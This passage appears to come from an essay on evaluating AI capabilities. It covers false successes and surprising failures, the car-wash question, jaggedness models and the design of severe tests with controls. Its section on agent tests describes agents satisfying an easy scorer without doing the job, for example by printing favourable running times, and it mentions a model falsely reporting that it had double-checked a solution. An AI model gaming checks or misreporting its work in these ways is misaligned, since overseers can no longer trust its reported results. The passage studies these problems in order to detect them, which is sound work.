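This result counts against the idea that people will generally abandon a tool because it fails at easy things. The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so an effect of that size is unlikely in this setting, but a smaller one is still possible. After statistical adjustment, the estimated difference was about 1 cent, with a standard error of about 1 cent. The true figure could therefore be as high as 3 cents, which is about the effect of two additional errors. The diagrams also had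 only three to seven boxes, with the "easy" errors on those with three to five and the "hard" errors on those with five to seven. That is a much narrower range of difficulty than from primary-school sums to problems that most adults fail.

The bids measured reliance rather than surprise. Participants bid after seeing all ten attempts and a summary of the results, when any surprise at the first easy failure may have worn off. In a questionnaire, though, those who had seen easy errors lowered their opinion of AI's usefulness more than the others did (p = 0.036). The experiment also didn't test whether a false success makes people overconfident, because the tool's successes weren't misleading.

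Anthis and colleagues suggest that people's reliance on a tool depends on whether its strengths and weaknesses match what they expect, and on how clearly they can see those strengths and weaknesses. A calculator is very good at arithmetic and can't do anything else, but people rely on it because they know exactly what it can and can't do. In the experiment, all the errors fell at one end of the scale, so the pattern was easy to learn. The warfarin examiner had seen only one right answer and one wrong one, too few to tell what the system could do.

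## What a surprising failure says about the earlier success

The warfarin examiner's system picked fluconazole for both of her questions, which was right for the first and wrong for the second. Three explanations of the failure lead to different conclusions about the earlier success.

The success may have been false, with the system guessing or following a shortcut because it never had the ability to work out how drugs interact. Or the system may be able to identify drugs that strengthen warfarin but not those that weaken it, in which case the pass was genuine and only her claim was too broad. It may also be able to identify both, but something interfered with that ability on the second question. For example, if she asked it at the end of a long conversation about drugs that strengthen warfarin, the system may have missed the change to "weakens".

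She can tell these explanations apart by testing further.

| Explanation | Rerun both questions | Ask new questions of both kinds | Remove incidental obstacles from the failed question |
|---|---|---|---|
| False success | A lucky pass often disappears, but a shortcut's pass stays | Fails often on both kinds | Still fails |
| Real but local ability | The pass and the failure both recur | Passes on drugs that strengthen, fails on drugs that weaken | Still fails |
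| General ability, masked | The pass recurs, and so does the failure while the obstacle remains | Passes on both kinds wherever the obstacle is absent | Passes |

Suppose she finds the three explanations equally likely, and a system passes 90% of the questions it has the knowledge for and 25% of the others. If it passes three new questions about drugs that strengthen warfarin, the probability of a false success falls from 33% to 1%. The other two explanations remain equally likely, because the passes were equally probable under both. She then asks three questions about drugs that weaken warfarin, plainly worded and each in a fresh conversation. Three passes would raise the probability of a masked general ability to 98%, while three failures would raise the probability of a local ability to 98%.

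When she removes obstacles, she has to avoid giving away the answer. If she adds that rifampicin makes the liver break down warfarin faster, a pass shows only that the system can understand what it was told.

### Letter counting and tokens

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) treat the step from a failure to a missing ability as an argument about the best explanation. If a model has a capability, it should succeed at every type of task for which that capability is enough. If it fails at one of them, the capability is no longer the best explanation of its successes, and we should be less confident that the model has it. They accept this reasoning only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having the capability.

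Grzankowski and colleagues use the well-known example of language models failing to count the letter "r" in "strawberry". Before a model receives the word, software cuts it into tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and the model has no direct access to the letters inside them. They compare this to a limit of perception, so the mistake is little evidence about whether the model can count.

That explanation can be tested by putting spaces between the letters or letting the model run a program that splits the word. If tokens are the obstacle, the model should then do much better. If it still miscounts, something else is wrong too. Even if tokens explain the failure, it still matters to anyone who needs letters counted, such as a crossword editor.

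People have similar lapses. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Nobody concludes from this that they don't know the story. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that some smaller or older language models make the same mistake.

### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. This failure alone does not prove that the assistants lack common sense.

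The company Opper put the car wash question to 53 models. Its post *"Car Wash" test with 53 models* reports that 11 answered correctly on a single run, but only 5 did so on all ten further runs. GPT-5 was right in seven of the ten. Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* adds that GLM-4.7 got the single run wrong and then six of the ten right. A screenshot of GLM-4.7 failing once would have been as poor a guide to its reliability as a screenshot of GPT-5 succeeding once. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% gave the correct answer, which was to drive.

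Chance doesn't explain all the failures, since GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and others were wrong every time. But their failure depended on the prompt. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) tested a version with a distance of 100 metres 20 times under each of six conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered correctly when given only the question. Instructions to work through the situation, task, action and result raised its accuracy to 85%. Adding background about the user and the car raised it to 95%, and combining every kind of instruction in the study raised it to 100%.

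A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested the newer Sonnet 4.6. With the same reasoning instructions alone, the model was right in all 100 runs. The instructions were then placed inside two long prompts of the kind companies use in their products. The model was right in 0 of 20 runs with one prompt and 6 of 20 with the other. It explained that the car has to be there in only 2 of those 6 correct answers, so some of the other 4 may have been false successes.

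The software around the model matters as well. Christopher Horrocks (2026), in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 failed with their "thinking" setting off and passed with it on. DeepSeek R1 failed in April and passed in May. In April, its written reasoning reached the right answer, but then treated the question as a riddle and ended with "walk". Horrocks attributes the later pass to an update, but he scored only single runs, so the change may be due to luck.

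All this looks like a masked ability. But correct answers to the car-wash question can mislead too, because a model will answer "drive" if it treats driving as the safe answer to every question of this kind. Li and colleagues tested for this by removing the hidden requirement. Someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash should walk. They wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios in which a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, reverses the sensible choice, and checked the answers with human raters. They then calculated

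selectivity = (share of cautious choices when the requirement applies) − (share of cautious choices when it doesn't)

Selectivity is 0 for a model that always makes the cautious choice, such as driving, and 1 for a perfect model. Claude Opus 4.6 made the cautious choice every time it was needed, but also 18% of the time when it wasn't, so its selectivity was 0.82. The rate of needless caution ranged from 12% to 39% across the ten models tested and was 10% for the raters. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, had a selectivity of 0.88. The raters had 0.87, but that figure is inflated because their answers were also used to decide which scenarios to keep.

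The same problem affects attempts to remove a mask. Li and colleagues tried three general instructions, such as to list the conditions for reaching the goal, on four models. Only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved selectivity, and by just 0.04. Some of the gain Jo measured may therefore have come from a general push towards driving, since he asked only a question whose right answer was "drive". But in the follow-up's 100 perfect runs, the model gave the correct reason every time, which such a push would not easily explain.

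The viral car wash failure was typical of only one kind of everyday problem. When the hidden requirement was that an object had to be present, as at the car wash, the ten models met it 73% of the time. They met the other four kinds of requirement, such as whether a shop offers the service at all, 92–100% of the time. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. The failure therefore supports the claim that these models often give answers that leave behind the thing that needs the service. Neither the failure nor a single correct "drive" answer would show whether they can take account of unstated requirements in general.

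Models look much worse on a larger collection of such questions. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,145 requests that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized the problem and declined 54.8% of the time, and eight models did so less than 30% of the time. But the researchers had revised the requests and kept those that a strong model failed, which is selective reporting that favors failures instead of successes. They acknowledge this by describing the collection as a way to expose weaknesses rather than measure how common they are.

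Wu and colleagues also asked models about the missing requirement without the surrounding task, and the models could often supply it. They conclude that the task suppressed knowledge the models had. They checked this on cases where a model had noticed the problem and gone along with the request anyway, so the result tells us less about cases where it noticed nothing. Whether the task masked an ability also depends on which ability is being claimed. The models could recall that a slotted spoon doesn't hold water, but planning practical tasks requires using such facts without being asked, and on these requests they often didn't.

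### Gans's model of jaggedness

A system can also fail after a genuine success even when nothing masks its ability. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) shows how this can happen when a system's knowledge is patchy. He credits the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some tasks but worsened it on others that looked similar.

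In the model, tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. At scattered points, the system knows the right answer. Between two such points it makes the best estimate it can, by drawing a straight line from one known answer to the next, while the true answer wanders unpredictably. If a task lies at a distance *a* from the known point on one side and *b* from the one on the other, the expected squared error is

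error = (a × b) / (a + b)

The error is zero at each known point and largest halfway between two neighboring ones. Its average over the gap between them is one-sixth of the gap's length.

Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge. Suppose safe 2-metre spans alternate with 8-metre spans that sag. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge walks 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under her feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If the pylons stand at random places, the average span under a walker's feet is twice as long as the average span of the bridge.

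A tester who draws one question from each gap will find an average squared error of 0.83 (5/6). Users whose tasks are spread evenly along the line will see an average of 1.13 (6.8/6), which is 36% higher, because more of their tasks fall in wide gaps, where errors are larger. The tester's figure is still an accurate average over gaps, and no success in the test was false.

Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres and lowers the walker's average to 3.4 metres, but she still spends 80% of her walk on the longer spans. A better system may therefore make fewer errors everywhere while its weak areas stand out as much as before. Gans uses this to explain why surprising failures persist as benchmark scores rise. Users gain most if they can see the pylons, because they can then use the system on the short spans and do the rest themselves.

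The 36% depends on how the tester and the users choose their tasks. A tester who sampled evenly along the bridge would also have found 1.13. Real users' tasks aren't spread evenly, though. If developers train a system most on what people ask most often, users will spend more of their time on short spans and may meet fewer errors than a test suggests. Gans's model proves that an accurate average can understate the errors users meet, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

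### An experiment on where jaggedness comes from

Nobody knows exactly which intermediate steps a task requires of a large language model, or whether the model carries them out. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) therefore trained small networks, with about 40,000 parameters each, on a game in which he knew every step.

The game has two layers. Each round shows a board of four records, and each record puts a weight into one of five slots. The lower layer adds up the weights in each slot. The upper layer uses only the total in slot 1, which makes the board low (up to 1), high (2 or more) or neutral. A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. When the switch is off, the next board has a 50% chance of being low, 25% neutral and 25% high. When it is on, the chances of low and high are swapped. The network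 has to predict these probabilities, so it needs to keep track of earlier boards as well as use the current one.

Tsiokos trained networks on the predictions alone, then tested what the networks had learned about the totals using internal probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal states. Training raised the share of new boards on which a probe could read the total in slot 1 from 26–37% to 97–98%. For the four slots that don't affect the prediction, the share fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. In another version of the game, where all five slots affected the prediction, probes could read all five after training. The networks had mostly learned the part of the lower layer that their task required.

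The networks' average error was tiny, far below the limit Tsiokos had set. But on some board sequences he constructed, the predicted probabilities were off by about 25 percentage points, as large an error as having the switch in the wrong position. In a later set of networks, nearly all the misread boards had slot-1 totals close to the cutoffs between low, neutral and high. The networks' abilities were real but held only over a limited range, and the failures occurred near the edges of that range.

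Other failures looked more like masking. Some networks had also learned to output the five totals, mostly correctly, but the part that made predictions did not receive them. These networks misread 331, 725 and 637 of 24,435 boards in three training runs. When Tsiokos connected the totals to the part that made predictions and kept training both parts, the numbers fell to 117, 43 and 39. The format of the totals also mattered. Networks given perfectly correct totals misread at most 2 boards when each possible total had its own input, but 10 to 317 when each total was given as a fraction. Tsiokos kept the training data the same in these comparisons, so gaps in coverage like those in Gans's model can't be the whole explanation.

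Tsiokos examined 162 selected sequences, and the networks exceeded his error limit on 42. In 20 of these the network had misread the current board, and in 3 the problem was how it carried information from round to round. He could not explain the other 19. Even networks that received exact totals sometimes failed his tests. Nearly half the failures in a 40,000-value network went unexplained even though every correct step was known, so a confident explanation of one odd answer from a commercial model deserves some suspicion. The experiment covers one artificial game and three training runs per condition, and Tsiokos leaves open whether larger systems behave the same way.

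### Cognitive dark matter

In Gans's model the gaps fall at random, but Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) think that real gaps follow a pattern. Developers train models largely on what people write and do, which seldom records the thinking behind it. *Cognitive Dark Matter* is named after the paper's term for mental functions that strongly shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it, such as noticing one's own mistakes, switching strategy, learning over a lifetime and understanding other people's feelings. The training data carries little trace of these functions, so models learn them poorly, and benchmarks seldom measure them, so developers often miss the weakness.

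The researchers asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to build a web app for practising three chess positions in which one move gives checkmate. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code, including a board with draggable pieces. Their most common error was to include invalid positions, such as ones where Black was already in check on White's turn. They could have tested the positions with a chess library that the program already used. A novice programmer might have struggled with the board but would have tried out the exercises.

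As statistical evidence, Mineault and colleagues compare the length of task a model completes 80% of the time with the length it completes half the time. If a model were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute, the ratio of the first to the second would be about 0.3. It has been about 0.2 since GPT-4, while the 50% length rose from 4 minutes to 16 hours. For people it is 0.04, which they take as a sign that people recover from mistakes during long tasks. But the lower ratio doesn't mean people are more reliable overall. With a 50% length of 16 hours, a ratio of 0.2 gives an 80% length of about three hours, and a ratio of 0.04 gives one below 40 minutes.

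One proposal is to train models on eye movements, recordings of people thinking aloud, brain activity and the hidden variables in psychologists' models of behaviour. Nobody has yet done this at scale, so for now the proposal is only a plausible explanation of past failures, and almost any failure can be blamed on something missing from the data. The proposal would gain support if models trained on such data made fewer odd mistakes in tasks unlike those in the data.

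### Sotala's argument from surprising failures

The most ambitious conclusion from such failures is that a whole line of AI research lacks something essential. Kaj Sotala (2025) argued for this in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, a forum post about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can handle new problems as broadly as people do.

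His examples came from his own use of models and from other people's. One was a puzzle in which six labelled pieces had to slide around a three-by-three grid into a new arrangement in as few moves as possible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved pieces illegally and lost track of them while reporting that it had double-checked its solution. GPT-4.5 gave a "carefully reasoned and optimized" minimum of 30 moves, when 15 are enough. Models told to ask one question at a time asked several. In a story Claude wrote, a character left an item in a jacket in a closet and later touched it in her pocket.

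Sotala thought developers could easily train models to do each of these things, but he argued that the models' existing training covered so much that it should already have been enough. Since it wasn't, he inferred that they apply stereotyped patterns without looking closely at the problem, and so would fail at the new problems an AGI must handle. He added that if later models passed all his examples, that would be "zero evidence" that they could reach AGI, because developers might have fixed only those cases.

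That last claim holds only if developers would almost certainly have fixed them. Say a model with the general ability passes an example 95% of the time. If a model without it would pass 90% of the time after training on the example, a pass is almost no evidence of the ability. If a model without it had no chance to train on the example and would pass only 20% of the time, a pass should raise confidence that a model has the ability from 50% to 83%. Something close to the second case happened almost at once. Commenters reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released the same month, solved the sliding puzzle. o3 did so by writing a search program from scratch. Models take months to build, so these two could hardly have learned the answer from his post.

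Sotala's own notes also contain evidence of masking. When he first asked Claude in general terms how to find the shortest solution to such a puzzle, it named a suitable method. When he then gave it the actual pieces, it wrote and ran code that found the 15-move answer. He thought models often have the knowledge to solve a problem but don't apply it without a nudge. A commenter replied that most students also need prompting to apply what they learned at school in a new setting.

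One commenter compared the failures to optical illusions, which longer training in step-by-step reasoning might overcome, and proposed checking in late 2025 or early 2026 whether they were still there. Another warned that critics had often declared some failure a fundamental limit, only for the next models to overcome it within months. Sotala answered that he was instead predicting that models would learn these particular tasks but keep failing at others in puzzling ways. After the discussion, though, he lowered his confidence that reasoning models wouldn't change the overall picture from 70% to at most 30%.

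He was right to lower it. He had expected models to improve on benchmarks while "failing to produce much in the way of novel results". In 2026 AI systems produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations and hundreds of other new mathematical results, and GPT-6.2 Astra mastered unfamiliar games without instructions. Reasoning models already existed when he wrote, so much of this came from extending a method he knew about and doubted. If the later improvements count as qualitative breakthroughs, his argument no longer rules out much.

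His prediction of further puzzling failures has held up better. The car-wash question appeared ten months after his post, and many of the models that failed it were far stronger than the ones he had tested. But the prediction is weak, because people who search through millions of answers will find odd failures in any imperfect system. He also made a more specific prediction, that reasoning models would progress mainly where answers are easy to check. The evidence so far partly supports it. In the same year as the mathematical proofs, models designed AI tests for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

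## How to design tests that a lucky system would fail

A pass supports the claim that a system has an ability only if the system would probably have failed without that ability. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test that meets this requirement severe. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*, explains that severity in Mayo's sense is a property of a test, a result and a conclusion together. The same pass can therefore be strong evidence for one claim and hardly any evidence for another.

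Suppose that systems without an ability pass a probe under fewer than 30% of its possible wordings. One pass is then weak evidence of the ability, because a system without it may have nearly a 30% chance of passing. If the tester draws five wordings at random and requires a pass on all of them, that chance falls below 0.3^5, or about 0.24%.

The calculation is invalid if the tester picks the wordings after seeing the results. If a system passes with 15 of 50 wordings, the tester can report five of the passes and leave out the failures.

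Demanding five out of five also rejects many able systems. A system that succeeds on 90% of wordings will miss at least one of the five 41% of the time. A longer test with a lower pass mark is more accurate. If the tester draws 20 wordings and requires at least 13 successes, the able system fails only 0.04% of the time, and a system that succeeds on 30% of wordings passes 0.13% of the time.

A test's severity and the probability that the claim is true are different quantities. Suppose only 100 of 10,000 systems have the ability. Nearly all of the 100 pass the 20-wording test, but so do about 13 of the other 9,900, so roughly one in nine of the systems that pass lacks the ability.

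A test can also be good at detecting one cause of lucky passes but useless for detecting another. Asking the same question in twenty wordings can expose a system whose answers depend on wording, but not one that picks fluconazole whenever it sees warfarin.

### Publishing the plan in advance

Researchers in psychology and medicine often preregister their studies, which means they record their hypotheses, methods and analyses in a time-stamped document before they begin. The psychologist Daniël Lakens defends this practice because it lets outsiders judge how severe a test was. Selective reporting and similar habits make a false claim more likely to pass, and readers can spot them by comparing the plan with the published study. Lakens and colleagues would ideally like the plan to include code that analyses the data automatically, which leaves little to decide afterwards.

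Rubin disagrees, partly because Lakens also appeals to Karl Popper, who had a different idea of severity. Popper measured it by how much a hypothesis *h* raises the probability of the evidence *e*, given background knowledge *b*:

severity = P(e | h and b) / P(e | b)

This formula does not take into account how the researcher arrived at the hypothesis or obtained the evidence. Popper assumed that scientists favour their own theories, and relied on other scientists to criticise those theories. Rubin concludes that preregistration does not help in judging severity as Popper understood it.

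He is right about the formula, but its result depends on how you describe the evidence. The warfarin examiner began undecided, so she gave a pass a 57.5% chance, and an able system passes 90% of the time. "The system passed" therefore has a severity of 0.9/0.575, or 1.57. "The best of five tries passed" has a severity of only 1.13. She can use the second description only if she knows about the other tries, and a published plan is one way to find out.

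Rubin also objects to preregistered plans that allow changes, which supporters of preregistration defend with the slogan "a plan, not a prison". If researchers may alter the procedure in response to the data, nobody knows how often they would do so if the study were repeated many times, so nobody can say how often the procedure would pass a false claim.

Suppose the tester set a pass mark of 65% for her 20 wordings, or 13 passes, and then dropped three wordings as ambiguous. If the system had failed all three, it now needs only 12 passes out of the remaining 17. A system that passes under 30% of wordings would get at least 12 passes out of the original 20 up to 0.51% of the time, compared with up to 0.13% for at least 13. Even if she was right about all three, she might not have noticed the ambiguity if the system had passed them, and another time she might have dropped none, or six.

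This is a real problem, but AI testers can correct the wordings, publish a new plan and run the test again on 20 new ones, which is seldom possible in a clinical trial. They can also report the score both with and without the dropped items. But preregistration can't improve a bad test, because a tester can faithfully follow a published plan for an exam in which the longest option is always right.

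### The claim, its rivals and the variants

The examiner's claim that the system "knows pharmacology" is too vague for a severe test, because no particular failure would count against it. A usable claim specifies the task, the conditions and the success rate. She might claim that the system, without web access, can correctly answer at least 90% of plainly worded questions about which of several common drugs strengthens or weakens the effect of warfarin.

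*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) sorts test questions by four features that help in writing such a claim: the information the model works from, the type of task, the operations that lead to the answer, and the form the answer must take.

Mayo thinks that each experiment supports only a narrow claim, and that researchers have to build up to broad claims piece by piece. Critics cited by Rubin object that a broad claim is then always less probable than any of its parts. That is true. If pharmacology had ten independent parts and an examiner was 95% sure that the system had mastered each one, she should be only about 60% sure that it had mastered them all.

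Next, the tester needs a list of other ways the system could have passed. Voudouris, who studies AI with methods from animal psychology, takes an example from George Romanes, a 19th-century writer on animal intelligence. A cat opened a door by hanging from the handle with one paw, pressing the latch with the other and pushing against the doorpost with her hind legs. If she understood the latch, she could probably open a slightly different door. If she was imitating people, she would need to see someone open the new door first. If she had learned by trial and error, almost any change to the door might stop her. If she was responding to the door's colour, repainting it would stop her.

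A variant is useful if the rival explanations predict different results for it. The options in the examiner's first question were fluconazole, rifampicin, carbamazepine and St John's wort. The table shows the chance of a right answer on three variants of that question. The "weakens" variant replaces carbamazepine and St John's wort with two drugs that hardly affect warfarin.

| What the system does | Original question, reworded | Amiodarone in place of fluconazole | "Weakens" instead of "strengthens" |
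|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Always picks fluconazole if it can | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Picks the odd one out | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Knows which drugs affect warfarin, but not how | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Knows only which drugs strengthen warfarin | 90% | 90% | 33% |
| Knows both kinds | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The odd-one-out rule is easy to overlook. Three of the original options weaken warfarin, so a system that knows which drugs resemble each other could pick fluconazole without reading the question. The examiner's second question had the same flaw, because rifampicin was the only option that weakens warfarin.

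Rewording barely separates these explanations, but the "weakens" variant separates the last row from all the others. A system that fits the most successful rival explanation still passes that variant half the time, so the examiner needs several such questions about different drugs. If she asks 20 and requires at least 16 right answers, that system would pass 0.6% of the time and the able system 96%.

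Testers can only choose variants to rule out explanations they have thought of. The commission that examined Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, looked for trickery and missed the questioners' unintentional head movements, which told him when to stop tapping.

Changing a single detail is sometimes enough to expose a lucky pass. Voudouris describes an early test of whether language models can reason about beliefs, in which a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Several models correctly answered that someone who had read the label without looking inside would expect chocolate. When researchers made the bag transparent, so that anyone could see the popcorn, the models they tested still answered "chocolate".

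If memory might explain a pass, the tester can use a newer task of the same kind. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty of the strategy game Slay the Spire. The game is almost ten years old and the models have a lot of information about it, so Epoch's researchers also tried the sequel, which came out in 2026. At the hardest setting, Astra won 17% of runs in the original and 35% in the sequel.

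The sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's, so the higher figure doesn't rule out that memory helped. Top human players win an estimated 85% of runs at the hardest setting in the original and about 95% in the sequel. But a model that relied only on what it had read about the first game would probably have done much worse in the second.

### Deciding what counts as a pass

The tester should decide on the scoring rule before the first run and try it on answers she has already judged. These should include right answers in unusual forms, plausible wrong answers and an empty reply. Testing an empty reply would have exposed the fault that let an idle agent pass 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks.

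Li and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu gave a model further training that improved it on nearly every benchmark but lowered its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, by 46.82%, to 25.14. The model often gave the right answer and then kept writing, because a setting had stopped it from learning when to end a text. The low score made it seem that the training had damaged the model's reasoning. After the researchers corrected the setting, without changing the training data, the score rose to 66.44, higher than before the extra training.

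A model that can't stop writing has a real defect that its users would have noticed. Its low score was a false failure only as a measure of reasoning. To distinguish poor reasoning from a failure to stop, a tester has to read a sample of the failed answers. This takes time but often reveals a fault that no number of extra runs would reveal.

### Many wordings or many runs

Suppose 30% of a probe's wordings always work and the rest never do. A tester who runs one wording 200 times will get a score of either 0% or 100%. If she instead divides the 200 runs equally among 20 randomly chosen wordings, her scores will centre on 30%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

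For *w* random wordings with *r* runs each, the variance of the average score is

variance = B / w + W / (w × r)

Here *B* is the variance of the success rate between wordings. *W* is the average, over all wordings, of the variance from chance within each wording, which is *p*(1 − *p*) for a wording with success rate *p*. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression.

In the example, every wording has a success rate of 0 or 1, so *W* is 0 and *B* is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. With 20 wordings, the standard error is √(0.21/20), or about 10 percentage points, however many times the tester repeats each one. If she used her 200 runs on 200 different wordings, the standard error would fall to about 3 points.

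In the opposite case, every wording works 30% of the time, so *B* is 0, *W* is 0.21, and the standard error is 3 points however the 200 runs are divided among wordings. For a fixed number of runs, using more wordings therefore never makes the average less precise, and may make it far more precise.

Some repetition is still useful. A system might always pass on 30% of wordings and always fail on the rest, or it might have a 30% chance of passing on any wording. If the tester runs 200 wordings once each, she will see about 60 passes in both cases and won't know whether passing depends on wording or on luck. If she runs 100 wordings twice each, she can tell, because the two runs of a wording always agree in the first case and disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7) in the second. To learn whether a system succeeds every time, which pass^k measures, she needs more runs of each wording.

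If a system's success varies from drug to drug, 20 wordings of one question about fluconazole will not show how it does on other drugs. To test a claim about warfarin in general, the examiner should add new drugs before new wordings.

The formula assumes that the wordings are a random sample, but nobody has a list of all possible wordings. If a tester writes four wordings and makes five near copies of each, she may in effect have only four, which would raise the standard error in the first case to 23 points. It helps to have several people write the wordings or to take them from real users' questions. Someone also has to check that the wordings all mean the same thing.

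### Controls

A control shows what besides the tested ability can produce a pass. The simplest control removes something the task requires, as in the tests of medical image questions without the images. If the system still picks the right drug when it sees the four options without the question, the options give the answer away. If accuracy is 80% with the question and 25% without it, nearly all the success above guessing depends on the question. If accuracy without the question is 70%, a high score is weak evidence that the system knows pharmacology.

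Running this control, which leaves out the question, takes almost no effort, but the results need careful interpretation. A good system may reply that the question is missing, and the scorer will count that reply as a failure.

Another control is to use matched pairs, as the car-wash study did, in which a small edit changes the right answer. The examiner could offer the same four drugs twice, asking once which one strengthens warfarin and once which one weakens it, and give credit only if both answers are right. A system that ignores the verb and always picks the same drug passes no pairs. A system that guesses at random passes one pair in 16, and one that gets 90% of single questions right passes about 81%. However, pairs double the number of runs, and some abilities don't have a natural opposite.

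Tests of agents need a further control because an agent may find a way to satisfy the scorer without doing the job. A tester can score the same work twice, once with a scorer that is easy to game and once with a robust one. If the task is to speed up 50 slow programs, the first scorer could read the running time that each program prints. The robust scorer would time each program with a separate clock that the agent can't reach, and check that the program still gives the right output on new inputs.

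If 40 programs pass the easy scorer and 28 pass the robust one, at least 12 of the 40 passes were false. There could be 15 false passes, if another 3 programs passed only the robust scorer because they printed the time in an unexpected format. The tester should then read all 18 programs on which the scorers disagree, since the easy scorer passed some bad programs and failed some good ones.

The gap doesn't prove that the agent cheated, because an honest attempt to speed up a program can also break it. Robust scoring takes a lot of resources, so with a large test it may be practical only for a random sample. Its value depends on whether the tester has thought of the tricks an agent might use.

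### Control tasks for internal probes

Success can also mislead researchers who look inside a model. They might train a probe to tell from the model's internal activity whether each word is a noun, a verb or something else. The probe may do this well by memorizing which words in its training examples were nouns, so its success doesn't establish that the model represents parts of speech.

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always belong to category 7, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The language model can't have learned random labels, so success on the control task shows how much the probe can memorize. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The car-wash study uses "selectivity"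 for a different measure.

Suppose a large probe gets 97% on parts of speech and 90% on the random labels, while a simpler one gets 96% and 70%. The simpler probe is slightly less accurate, but its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, is 26 points rather than 7, so its success is better evidence about the model. When Hewitt and Liang tested ELMo, a language model from 2018, they found that popular kinds of probe had low selectivity. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate at parts of speech than probes on its second, but the second-layer probes were much more selective. Accuracy alone would have been misleading about which layer represents parts of speech better.

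A selective probe shows that information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. Some of Tsiokos's small networks held nearly correct totals that never reached the part making the predictions. To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the output changes.

### Giving an able system a fair chance

A test that every system fails would never produce a false success, but it would be useless. The tester also has to check that a system with the ability would probably pass.

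Practice questions help when the format is unfamiliar. The examiner could show the system three solved questions about capital cities, laid out like her drug questions, which would teach the format without teaching any pharmacology. She could also include a few very easy questions, such as which of four words names a fruit. If the system fails those, its score on the drug questions probably reflects a problem with the format.

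Other failures come from steps that the tester doesn't mean to test. In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in models that handle images and video as well as text. They divided ten tasks into 46 steps and recorded which steps depend on others. For example, a model may have to work out the camera's viewpoint before it can put events in order. They then tested 12 models on the steps with no help, with the right answers to earlier steps, and with wrong ones.

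On reasoning steps, the models were right 41% of the time without help and 72% of the time when given the correct answers to earlier steps. More than half of the apparent reasoning failures therefore came from earlier mistakes. On spatial and temporal steps, 72–75% of the errors remained even with the correct earlier answers, so the models were probably weak at those steps themselves.

In one task, giving the system the right answer to a single earlier step raised its final accuracy from 27% to 65%, which recovered 52% of the failures ((0.65 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) ≈ 0.52). Another step had lower accuracy, so a tester who judged the steps only by difficulty would have helped with the wrong one. On average, helping with the most influential step achieved 84% of the gain from helping with all of them.

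The wrong answers served as a control. They raised the accuracy of 10 of the 12 models on the reasoning steps. Because they could not have supplied correct facts, some of the benefit may have come from seeing how the problem divides into steps. Without this comparison, Hu and colleagues might have attributed the whole gain to the correct information.

Such a study takes a lot of work, and people had to prepare more than 33,000 questions for this one. Because the models had help, the 72% measures only how well they reason from correct observations. Someone who uses a model to find the cause of a traffic accident from a video also needs it to observe correctly.

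### Reporting every attempt

The tester should publish how many models, prompts, wordings and runs she tried, what she excluded and why, and how the system did on each item. For example, she might report that she asked about 20 drugs in matched pairs, ran each pair three times, and counted 49 passes out of 60, with 9 of the 11 failures on the same three drugs. A reader could then tell that the system is dependable on most of the drugs but should not be trusted on those three.

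If a tester publishes every question, the questions can end up in the next model's training data. She can instead publish the method, the results for each item and a few sample questions, and keep the other questions for later tests. Readers then have to trust her about the hidden questions, unless she lets an independent tester examine them.

### Estimating abilities from thousands of scores

A benchmark result alone can't show whether "reasoning" is one ability or several. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* studies this question statistically, using the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, ranging from counting objects to detecting sarcasm.

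To check that scores agree most where tests measure the same ability, psychologists use a factor model:

x = L f + e

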